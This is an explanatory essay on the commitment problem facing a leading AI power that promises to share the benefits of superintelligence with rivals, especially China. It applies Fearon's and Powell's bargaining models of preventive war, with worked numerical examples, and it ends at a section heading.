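# Commitment problems when a rising AI power promises to share after gaining dominance

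## The promise to share and why bargains can fail

In international relations, a commitment problem is a failure to reach a mutually beneficial deal because one side will later have reason to break it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars. It is also relevant to a strategy proposed by several prominent people in artificial intelligence (AI), in which one country or coalition (in practice the United States and its allies) gains a commanding lead in AI and then shares the benefits with those it has overtaken, above all China. If China's leaders do not believe the promise to share, they may prefer to race, sabotage the leading programme, or attack it while they still can.

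The debate depends on how large such a lead could become. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep doing so. A state with this advantage can therefore dictate the terms on which it lives with its rivals after a crisis, which winning the crisis alone would not allow.

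### The promise since 2024

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, probably even over a rival with nuclear weapons. He thought it fanciful to hope for a safety treaty during the race, and proposed offering China a deal once it was clear "that the US will decisively win". The US would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs and share "the peaceful benefits of superintelligence" in return for a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms. China's leaders would negotiate because they would know they could not win. He hoped the offer would also avert a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western efforts.

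Four months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a gentler version in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, scales up quickly and limits its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which he called the stick, and offers more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, in exchange for their support. Eventually, even the worst adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

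The two offers differ somewhat. Aschenbrenner promised to leave China's government alone. Amodei, a few paragraphs after proposing his bargain, hoped that democracies with superior AI could "win the information war" and open channels of information that autocracies could not block, and he imagined everyone carrying an AI adviser for dissidents. A Chinese official who read the whole essay would see the offer and, soon after, a description of what might follow it. Aschenbrenner's noninterference clause has a similar weakness. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that "whether the CCP survives" (the Chinese Communist Party) was one of the things at stake.

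Amodei compared his proposed incentive to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and Aschenbrenner pointed to the bargain in which states received peaceful nuclear help and agreed not to build bombs. But that bargain was with states that had no bomb. The AI version would require China to rely on American goodwill for its safety, which the Soviet Union did not have to do because it had tested its own bomb in 1949.

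Amodei has returned to the subject several times, and the offer to China has become less distinct. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, he urged the US government to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, as Goldstein and Salib recounted in Lawfare. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* said that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and described keeping a lead as a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states". A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition whose members would share chips and benefits among themselves and deny the chips to adversaries. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would join. For China, this plan looks more like an offer of conditional membership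 than a settlement between rivals.

By September 2026 the emphasis had moved to slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, "to the extent this is possible", with attention to verification. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quoted a different passage, in which he hoped that restrictions on China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". An industry commentator told the newspaper that the proposals were hostile and contradictory.

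Aschenbrenner's deal assumes that the contest effectively ends at some point. Anthropic now rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", although it also thinks that an advantage in computing power compounds into a durable lead. If the contest stays open, the laggard (the rival that expects to fall behind) keeps some leverage, and the leader keeps some reason to honour its promise. The commitment problem is harder if the leader no longer has anything to fear.

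American officials have talked more about winning than about sharing. The Biden administration restricted China's access to chips and expertise partly in the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Asked in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development, President Trump cited China and said "Whoever wins AI wins", as The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reported. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had written of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote both statements.

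China has also offered to share. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and said that China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. But China does not lead in AI, and it made the offer mainly to countries that are not its rivals, so the offer is weak evidence of how a dominant China would treat the United States. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If it did race and win, an American president would have to ask the same questions about a Chinese promise that Chinese leaders now have to ask about an American one.

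At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An incident channel can help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't settle who gets what if one of the two countries pulls ahead.

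### What a leader could share, and who would have to believe it

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on how the US government might trade AI benefits for international agreements, lists many benefits a leader could offer. The simplest is money, either as aid or as a percentage of the profits of an AI-driven index. Access to AI models is more sensitive, so the US could offer systems one to three generations behind its best, monitor their use, slow them down, or reserve the right to cut them off. Security benefits might include protection under the American nuclear umbrella, defences against missiles and bioweapons, or a commitment not to build AI with certain offensive abilities. The US could also give other governments a say in how it tests and deploys its systems. The list even includes assurances about the treatment of particular people, such as another state's party leaders, since in China's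 case those leaders would decide whether to accept a deal.

The post separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Most of the items on the list were chosen because they would probably not end the US lead. But the US could also take many of them back. For example, access through an American company's servers can be switched off. China would keep a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, whatever the US later decided, but handing them over would give away part of the lead. The post acknowledges that benefits alone might not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, likewise recommends sharing some power over the most capable systems along with their benefits.

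Countries other than China would also have to decide whether to believe the promise to share. A coalition like Amodei's depends on the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and they would want to know what they get for withholding these products from China. Poorer countries would have to decide whose offer to accept. Doubts in either group could weaken the coalition. Doubts in Beijing are more dangerous, because China's political and military leaders would be staking their own security on the promise and have the means to act if they judge it worthless.

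### Why states fight over what they could divide

War is puzzling if the people who start it are rational, because fighting destroys lives and wealth. The two sides could in principle agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself. Each state can then expect an average of 50 − 10 = 40 from a war. Any peaceful split that gives each state between 40 and 60 is therefore at least as good for both as war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is 20 wide because the war would destroy 20 in total.

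In general, if a state's chance of winning is *p*, and war would cost it *c*₁ and its opponent *c*₂, both as fractions of the prize, then that state's share can lie anywhere from *p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂. If its chance of winning were 80% and the costs stayed the same, the range would run from 70 to 90, which is as wide as before. So an imbalance of power does not by itself explain why states fight, because the weaker side can accept less.

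This calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds, can divide the prize as finely as they like, do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and will stick to the division once they have made it. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked which of these assumptions could, if false, lead rational states to fight.

Private information is one reason bargains can fail. If each state privately puts its own chance of winning at 75%, each expects 65 from a war, and no split of 100 gives 65 to both. They can't settle the disagreement just by sharing what they know, because both have reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state gains by bluffing, and a strong one may hide a capability that would lose its value once the enemy knew about it. AI makes this worse because two governments could reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. As Rendall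 and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

Fearon also considered goods that nobody can divide, such as a holy site, but he doubted that they explain many wars, since states can usually compensate each other on another issue or draw lots. Trump's slogan implies that AI is this sort of good, and only one state at a time can hold a decisive strategic advantage. But the benefits of that advantage, such as medicines, money, access to models and safety from attack, are much easier to divide, and the promise to share is an attempt to divide them.

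That leaves commitment problems, which can arise even when both sides know all the relevant facts and the prize divides easily. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their agreements, so a division lasts only while both sides prefer it to fighting. In the earlier even split, each side gets 50. If the leader's chance of winning a war later rises from 50% to 95%, it can expect 85 from fighting but only 50 from the old agreement. The laggard can foresee that its half, though safe today, will later depend on what a far stronger leader chooses to leave it.

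The leader asks the laggard to hold back while the laggard can still do something about the lead, and promises to share the gains later, when the laggard can do very little. *Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges that treaties, inspections, a good track record and valuables in escrow might all support such a promise in the near term, but may stop working once the leading country can defect with few consequences. A rival's belief that the leader will one day be able to walk away can wreck a deal, even if the rival is wrong about the technology.

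Aschenbrenner used much the same reasoning against arms control. He argued that no agreement to limit AI would hold during the race because a secret crash programme could bring an overwhelming advantage and "the temptation would be too great". He did not apply this to the winner's own promise, though elsewhere in the chapter he wrote that anyone would struggle to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". His answer, as far as he gave one, was that the laggard would have no alternative by then. But he also wanted the offer to prevent sabotage, which requires convincing leaders who still have an alternative. Once they have none, the offer hardly needs to be credible, and it is too late to prevent sabotage.

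### Preventive attack and the sources of distrust

A laggard might attack instead of accepting the promise, and that attack could be preemptive or preventive. A preemptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later, though the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. Writers on AI often call both "preemptive". *Sharing the AI Windfall*, for instance, suggests that China might "preemptively attack US data centers" to keep the US from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would be a preventive attack in the stricter usage. One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes also describes a danger of preventive attacks, in which states try to disable each other's superintelligence clusters before someone has "irreversibly pulled away".

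The difference affects what could calm the situation. A state that fears an attack next week may be reassured if it sees its rival stand its forces down. That gesture does much less to reassure a state that fears its own decline, because the forces it worries about do not exist yet.

Chinese leaders might think the American offer to share is a lie. They could point to *The AGI Entente Delusion*, in which Tegmark writes that some people privately refer to the entente strategy as "hegemony" or "crush China". Or they might misread an honest offer. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, relaying a critique from the magazine *Current Affairs*, faults Amodei for neglecting the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. In both cases the doubt is about sincerity, which makes it an information problem. American leaders have a real intention,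 and they might be able to reveal it by making sacrifices that a government with other intentions would refuse to make.

Chinese leaders might also believe the promise is sincere and still refuse the bargain. The president who makes the promise will leave office, and a successor who inherits a decisive strategic advantage will have different voters, different advisers and a rival that can no longer push back. Even the same president might see things differently from that position. Proof of good faith today does not remove this doubt about future incentives. Something would have to change what the leading country can do later, or what it would lose by breaking its word.

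Aschenbrenner reasons this way about a Chinese lead. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", he writes, and he accepts that a Chinese government with superintelligence might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone. He still concludes that losing the race and finding out is too great a risk for the US and its allies. Chinese leaders who know just as little about a future American government could reach the same conclusion about an American lead.

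## How shifting power produces war: the model and a worked example

The earlier example, in which 100 was split evenly once, showed why the leader might later want more, but not whether the laggard should fight to prevent that. That depends on how much the laggard can collect before power shifts, how little it will get afterwards, and how much it would lose in a war. In his 1995 article, Fearon combined these factors in a model where two states repeatedly divide the same good while one of them grows stronger.

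### The model, one period at a time

Suppose the good yields 1 unit in every period, such as a year's income from a territory or a year's influence over a region. At the start of each period, the leader demands a share. The laggard can accept what is left or go to war, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole good from then on.

Both states value the future somewhat less than the present. A unit received next period is worth δ today, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A unit received the period after that is worth δ², and so on. One unit every period forever, starting today, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

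The leader wins a war with probability *p*₁ in the first period and with a higher probability *p*₂ in every later one. War costs the laggard *c*. If the laggard fights straight away, it can expect

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*.

With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the expected payoff from war is 5 − 1 = 4. If war also costs the leader 1, the leader expects 4 too, and the two sides together get 8 from war instead of the 10 they could share in peace. The bargaining range therefore covers any permanent split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 per period. The easiest way to check whether the leader would stick to such a split is to start with the second period and work backwards.

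By then the laggard's only alternative to the leader's offer is a war it has less chance of winning, worth (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − δ) − *c*. The leader can offer just that much, which is 1 − *p*₂ − *c*(1 − δ) per period. If *p*₂ = 0.7, the laggard gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per period, worth 2 in all, and the leader keeps 0.8. Suppose the leader had promised 0.4, the least the laggard would accept in a permanent deal. The leader would earn 0.6 per period by keeping its promise and 0.8 by breaking it. It would face no penalty for breaking it, because the laggard does just as well by taking 0.2 as by fighting. Economists call a promise like this time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best one to announce now but not the best one to carry out later.

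The laggard can work all this out in the first period. The leader's best peaceful offer is to hand over the entire first unit and then, in later periods, whatever the laggard could get by fighting:

1 + δ[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − δ) − *c*].

In the example this is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. War is worth 4, so the laggard attacks.

For the general rule, write down that war is worth more than the best peaceful offer, and multiply both sides by 1 − δ:

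1 − *p*₁ − *c*(1 − δ) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − *p*₂) − δ*c*(1 − δ).

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves Fearon's condition for a preventive attack:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly the laggard's loss of military strength. The right side is its cost of fighting, scaled down because it incurs this only once. In the example, the left side is 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13 and the right side is 0.01.

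Now suppose the leader's chance rises only to 0.55. The laggard can then expect 0.35 per period later on, worth 3.5 in total, so the best peaceful offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. That is more than the 4 it expects from fighting now, so it does not fight. The leader can prevent war by giving up only 0.85 of the first unit. War breaks out once *p*₂ rises above about 0.57, so in this example a lasting gain of seven percentage points is enough to cause one. The threshold is that low partly because a war costs the laggard only a tenth of what the good is worth.

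### When the leader becomes fully dominant

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be certain to win, so *p*₂ = 1. Fearon's condition no longer works here because it gives the laggard a later share of 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1, which would require the laggard to keep paying the leader after it had nothing left. The condition also implies that the laggard would attack at any cost below 40, four times the value of the whole good.

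The laggard's share cannot fall below zero, so peace is worth at most 1 to the laggard, which is the whole of the first unit and nothing afterwards. War in the first period is worth 5 − *c*, so the laggard fights only if *c* is below 4.

So the expected damage from war can keep the peace even when the laggard expects to lose everything later. If war would do it 4.5 units of damage, fighting is worth 0.5, and it will accept half a unit now and nothing later. A country that expects nuclear retaliation for its attack could easily face damage above 4. But the laggard accepts this peace only because war would be worse, and the leader never has to share anything once it is dominant. We could therefore infer little about whether China believed an American promise from evidence that it would not attack.

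The same limit of 4 applies when *p*₂ is only 0.7. At that point the laggard's remaining chance of victory is worth 3, so if a war costs it more than 3, it has nothing to gain from fighting later. The leader can then take everything, just as if it were certain to win. A country that expects to lose more than it gains by fighting may therefore have to accept the leader's terms long before the leader is fully dominant.

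### Fighting with full information

Both states in the example know the odds, the costs and the date of the shift, and Fearon points out that they fight partly because they agree about these things. If the laggard wrongly believed that the leader's chance would rise to 0.55 instead of 0.7, it would accept the offer and there would be no war, at least for now.

The laggard, as the declining state, fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", rather than an attack. In the later periods the leader never attacks; it asks for more and gets it. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over a country that depended on it. Similarly, an American guarantee never to attack China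 would not address China's main worry, if that worry is about the terms it would have to accept.

Fearon also applies the model to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Fearon thinks such a deal would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Whatever its wider intentions, a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder in the Balkans, because Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon argues that fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but not that this reasoning caused the First World War by itself. At the start of the July crisis, they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

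The laggard has a commitment problem too. Suppose it could bind itself to fight in the second period unless it received 0.4. The leader would do no better by refusing, since a war at that point would be worth 6 to it, or 0.6 per period. The laggard could then safely wait. But the leader knows that the laggard will gain nothing by fighting over an offer of 0.2 once the second period arrives, so the threat is not credible.

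### Why the leader cannot pay in advance

If nobody believes the leader's promises, it could try to compensate the laggard up front. In the example with *p*₂ = 0.7, the laggard needs 4 to stay at peace. Its later share is worth 1.8 today, so the leader would have to hand over 2.2 in the first period, but only 1 unit is available then.

Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes this as a kind of liquidity constraint. The leader would gladly hand over enough to avoid war if it could, because with the laggard content at 4, the leader would end up with 6, compared with 4 from a war. Powell suggests that access to capital markets or help from third parties could ease the problem, since either could increase what the leader can hand over today. A lender who advanced the missing 1.2 units would prevent the war. But the lender would want repayment from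 a state that was about to become much stronger, so it might face the same commitment problem.

The constraint is likely to be tighter for AI than in the basic example, because most of the wealth that the leader offers to share doesn't exist yet. Suppose the good yields 1 unit now and 10 units in every later period, and the other numbers stay the same. A war today, in which the winner takes the whole growing stream, is worth 44.5 to the laggard. The best peaceful offer, which already includes the whole unit available now, is worth 27.1, so the leader is 17.4 units short. Greater future wealth therefore increases how much the leader must hand over now to keep the laggard at peace. The gap would be smaller if a war also destroyed much of the future wealth, for example by wrecking the factories that make advanced chips.

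### Powell's general condition

Fearon's result depends partly on the details of his game, in which the leader makes every demand and so keeps everything that peace saves. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) examined how much of the result holds without those details. He considered any situation in which two sides divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. In these situations, either side can use force to lock in an expected share, but force destroys some of the benefits, and the amount each side could lock in changes over time. Powell had already shown in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) that the same reasoning covers coups and civil wars as well as wars between states.

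Let *B* be the value of the whole stream. Let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what the leader and the laggard could each secure by fighting in period *t*, and *M*₁(*t*+1) what the leader could secure by fighting one period later. The leader will not accept less than *M*₁(*t*+1) when that period comes. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore the whole of the current unit plus δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. If that is less than *M*₂(*t*), no credible offer will satisfy the laggard. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

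δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left-hand side is the increase in the leader's power from one period to the next, with the later value discounted. The right-hand side is the surplus that the two parties save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the increase within a single period is larger than that surplus.

In the running example, the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the value of war to the leader rises from 4 to 6, and the left side of Powell's condition is 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4. That is less than 2, so the condition for inevitable war is not met, even though the laggard fights in Fearon's version. If the leader's chance rises to 0.8, the left side is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, which exceeds 2, so war is inevitable.

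The two results differ because they assume different divisions of the gains from peace in later periods. At *p*₂ = 0.7, Fearon's leader leaves the laggard 0.2 per period, but it could leave as much as 0.4 and still have no reason to fight. Peace would then be worth up to 4.6 to the laggard. For any *p*₂ between about 0.57 and 0.77, war or peace depends on whether the laggard can count on the leader to leave it more than the minimum. A reputation for fair dealing or a shared institution might provide enough assurance, even if it did nothing to limit the leader's strength. Above 0.77, even the largest share the leader could leave without having a reason to fight is too small to prevent war.

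A fully dominant leader that would still lose 1 by fighting could credibly promise the laggard up to 0.1 per period. If it would lose nothing by fighting, it could not credibly promise the laggard anything.

Powell also worked through a version that is kinder to the laggard, which makes all the offers and so keeps whatever peace saves. War destroys a fraction *d* of the good's value, and the leader's chance of winning rises by Δ. If both sides are very patient, the laggard fights when

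Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a war would destroy a tenth of the value, a gain of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it would destroy a third, the leader would have to gain more than 50 points, which is impossible if the two sides start out equal. Powell measures the costs of war as a fraction, which also avoids an oddity in Fearon's formula. Fearon's *c* is a fixed sum, so for very patient states it is almost nothing compared with an endless stream of benefits, and nearly any lasting shift leads to war.

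Other sources of conflict work in much the same way. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which is a sudden shift in power. Conceding a source of strength, such as high ground on a border, can also cause such a shift. Powell reports Fearon's earlier finding that states can trade such things peacefully as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. The danger arises when one more concession would change the balance sharply.

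### Why speed matters as well as size

In each period, the leader can hand over only that period's benefits. If its power grows slowly, it has more periods in which to compensate the laggard while the laggard is still strong. The rise from 0.5 to 0.7 caused a war when it happened all at once. We now spread the same rise over four periods, keeping Fearon's assumption that the leader drives the hardest bargain it can.

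| Period | Leader's chance of winning | Value of war to the laggard | Laggard's share that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 5 and after | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Each share is just large enough to make the laggard willing to wait, and none is larger than the 1 unit available. Discounted to the first period, the shares add up to exactly 4, the same as the laggard's payoff from war. The laggard still ends up with 0.2 per period, but it has received enough earlier that it would gain nothing by fighting.

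The length of a period is arbitrary, so what matters is how far the balance of power shifts in the time the leader needs to hand over a given amount. If the shift takes six months, only six months' worth of benefits can change hands before it is complete. This is especially worrying in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence could then arise very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage.

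However, *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) showed that even a relatively slow shift can lead to war if it goes on for long enough, sometimes only after a delay. In the running example, suppose that Powell's generous assumptions hold and the leader's chance of winning rises by 15 points a period, from 0.5 to 0.95 over three periods. No single step is large enough to meet Powell's condition. But even if the leader gave away everything for three periods, and afterwards kept only what it could have won by fighting, the laggard would receive about 3.8, compared with 4 from war. The laggard would therefore see a reason to attack if it looked three periods ahead, but not if it looked only one period ahead.

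### What the model assumes

The derivation rests on several assumptions, some of which political scientists dispute:

- Each state acts like a single person with fixed aims, and neither likes or dislikes risk for its own sake.
- Nobody can enforce an agreement between them.
- A war settles the matter for good. The winner decides how to divide the good in every later period, and the loser never gets another chance.
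- Both states know in advance how far power will shift and when, and the shift is permanent.
- Apart from war, neither state can do anything to stop or slow the shift.
- No third state joins in, and keeping an army costs nothing until the fighting starts.

Governments contain rival factions, and Powell shows that this can make war more likely. A ruling faction may choose to fight if winning would help it stay in power, even when two unified states would have settled. It prefers a large share of a smaller national pie to the risk that its domestic rivals will control a larger one.

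The assumption that nobody can stop the shift matters especially because the leader itself may want to stop it. Suppose the leader could reliably hold its chance of winning at 0.56 instead of letting it rise to 0.7. The laggard would then accept a peaceful deal worth 4, and the leader would keep 6, two more than it would get from a war. Fearon saw this logic in the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. The leader's restraint would work this way only if it were as hard to reverse as a transfer of land.

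The laggard may also be able to respond. In his later chapter, Powell admits that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that this "may seem substantively suspect". States choose how much to spend on weapons, so one that is falling behind can often make up some of the difference by spending more.

A lead may also be temporary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this literature to a possible American lead in AI and points out that adversaries might expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would only have to last until they did. In the example, suppose the leader's chance rises to 0.7 for one period and then falls back to 0.5. Even if the leader takes everything in that period, waiting is worth up to 4.24 to the laggard, so it does not attack. If the lead lasts for two periods, waiting is worth only 3.92 and the laggard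 fights. Brief total dominance would be more dangerous, because the leader would have a reason to attack before its advantage disappeared.

The cost of keeping up can also lead to war, even without a power shift. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter that Powell quotes, he told his secretary of state that the cost of indefinite readiness "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he doubted that it could afford to do so forever. A laggard that expected to spend heavily on an AI race for decades might have the same doubt, even if it thought it could keep pace.

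## Why a dominant power would have reason to break its promise

In the worked example, the leader took as much as it could in every period. A real leader might be less greedy and sincerely want to share, but even a sincere promise can be time-inconsistent, meaning that the leader may no longer want to keep it when the time comes.

### Why sincerity is not enough

Economists first studied this problem in governments that wanted only what was best for their citizens. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that has fixed aims, shares them with its citizens, and knows when and how strongly its policies will take effect. They showed that such a government can achieve less by always doing what is best at the time than by following a fixed rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explained that this was surprising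 because people expect a greedy despot to disappoint them, but not a government that isn't greedy and agrees with its citizens.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. But people know that once there are houses on the plain, the government will want to protect them. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. This can happen even if the government meant what it said when it made the announcement.

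Their other example, patents, is closer to the promise to share. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invest in research. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the best policy at that point is to cancel the patent. The government reaches this conclusion even when it considers all the future effects of its decision. It ignores only how expecting that decision affected inventors earlier, because it can no longer change what they did.

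The promise to share also benefits the leader before the power shift, by persuading the laggard not to race or attack. After the shift, the laggard has already held back, and keeping the promise can't gain the leader that restraint again. A conscientious American government might then decide that its own unemployed workers or the world's poorest countries needed its new wealth more than China did, or that advanced models were too dangerous to hand over. It could make either decision in good faith, and China would still lose its share. Governments usually keep a similar promise to inventors by honouring patents, but they want more inventions in future, and patent holders can go to court.

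In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described the "right" of a corporation to be sued as the power to make a promise. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend to a company that they could not take to court. He also imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would be better off if the prisoner could convince the kidnapper that he would keep quiet. In desperation, the prisoner could confess to something that the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. A state on the verge of dominance is in the prisoner's position. Others have little reason to believe its promises because it will soon be free to break them, so it might do better if breaking them would harm it.

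### Elites who promise to redistribute

Governments have faced a similar problem with their own citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, modelled a rich elite that governs a poor majority. In some periods the poor can revolt, and the elite can try to buy them off with transfers. When the danger passes, the elite stops paying. The poor expect this, so they may prefer to revolt while they can.

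The outcome depends on *q*, the probability that the poor will be able to revolt in any given period. If *q* is high, the elite expects to face the threat often, so its promise of transfers is fairly believable and it can stay in power. If *q* is low, the poor expect the transfers to stop soon, and the elite can prevent a revolution only by extending the vote, which lets the poor set taxes. A weaker and less organised opposition may therefore obtain the larger concession. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, created a welfare state. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% by 1927. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) featured the same reasoning prominently in its account of that year's economics prize, explaining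 that an autocrat's promise of economic reform is often not credible because he can break it.

When a leader is on its way to decisive strategic advantage, the laggard is like a population with one last chance to revolt, after which *q* falls to almost zero. In the model, such a population will not settle for money, because it needs a lasting share of power. Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI are designed to avoid giving the laggard such a share.

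Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, applied this reasoning to technology races. If the leader pays the laggard every year to stay out of the race, the payments will stop once the leader is so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader instead makes a single large payment at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. The previous section treated a lack of ready wealth as the main obstacle to paying in advance, but even a leader with the wealth would have to trust the laggard.

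### How large a promise others can enforce

Now suppose other countries can penalise the leader for breaking its word. The leader is dominant enough to keep the whole unit in every period, but it has promised the laggard a share *s*. If it reneges, it keeps *s* in that period and every later one, but from the next period onwards other countries make it lose *L* per period, perhaps by refusing to trade with it or sabotaging its data centres.

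If the leader keeps its promise, it receives (1 − *s*)/(1 − δ) in total. If it reneges, it receives

1 + δ(1 − *L*)/(1 − δ),

which is the whole unit now and 1 − *L* in every later period. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

*s* ≤ δ*L*.

The largest credible share is therefore slightly smaller than the damage that others can do to the leader each period. If δ = 0.9, the leader can credibly promise 0.27 when others can do 0.3 of damage per period, but only 0.018 when they can do 0.02.

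Dominance reduces *L*, the leader's loss from cheating, even if the leader is just as honest as before. An embargo does less harm to a leader that makes its own chips, and sabotage does less harm to one whose AI systems find and repair the damage.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that others punish the leader forever. If they stop after five periods, a loss of 0.3 per period makes the largest credible share only 0.11. The leader could also secretly supply weaker models than it had promised. If others took five periods to find out and start punishing it, the largest credible share would be about 0.18. Finally, punishment usually hurts the countries that carry it out, and a country still receiving its own share might not want to risk losing it for China's sake.

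*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out similar conditions for a lasting deal between the United States and China. Each country must be able to observe the other's strength and must care enough about future cooperation. Their growth must also be balanced enough that neither could win decisively by breaking the deal once. By definition, a leader with a decisive strategic advantage does not meet that last condition.

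A bad reputation might be part of *L*, since other states may not sign treaties with one that has cheated. But Schelling pointed out that people can stake their reputations only if they have an audience and there is some continuity between the present issue and later ones. A dominant state may not need other states to sign its next treaty. Patell and Guest argue that it could stop depending on the repeated dealings through which states hold each other to account. They doubt that its reputation would become worthless, because ruling the world by force could be much less attractive than being admired for making it prosperous. But they think the loss of reputation is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

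A good reputation is also evidence of character. If the United States had kept its promises for decades, Chinese leaders would have some reason to expect it to keep this one. But that record would come from years when other states could retaliate, so it would be much weaker evidence of how the United States would act once they no longer could.

### Shrinking penalties and changing leaders

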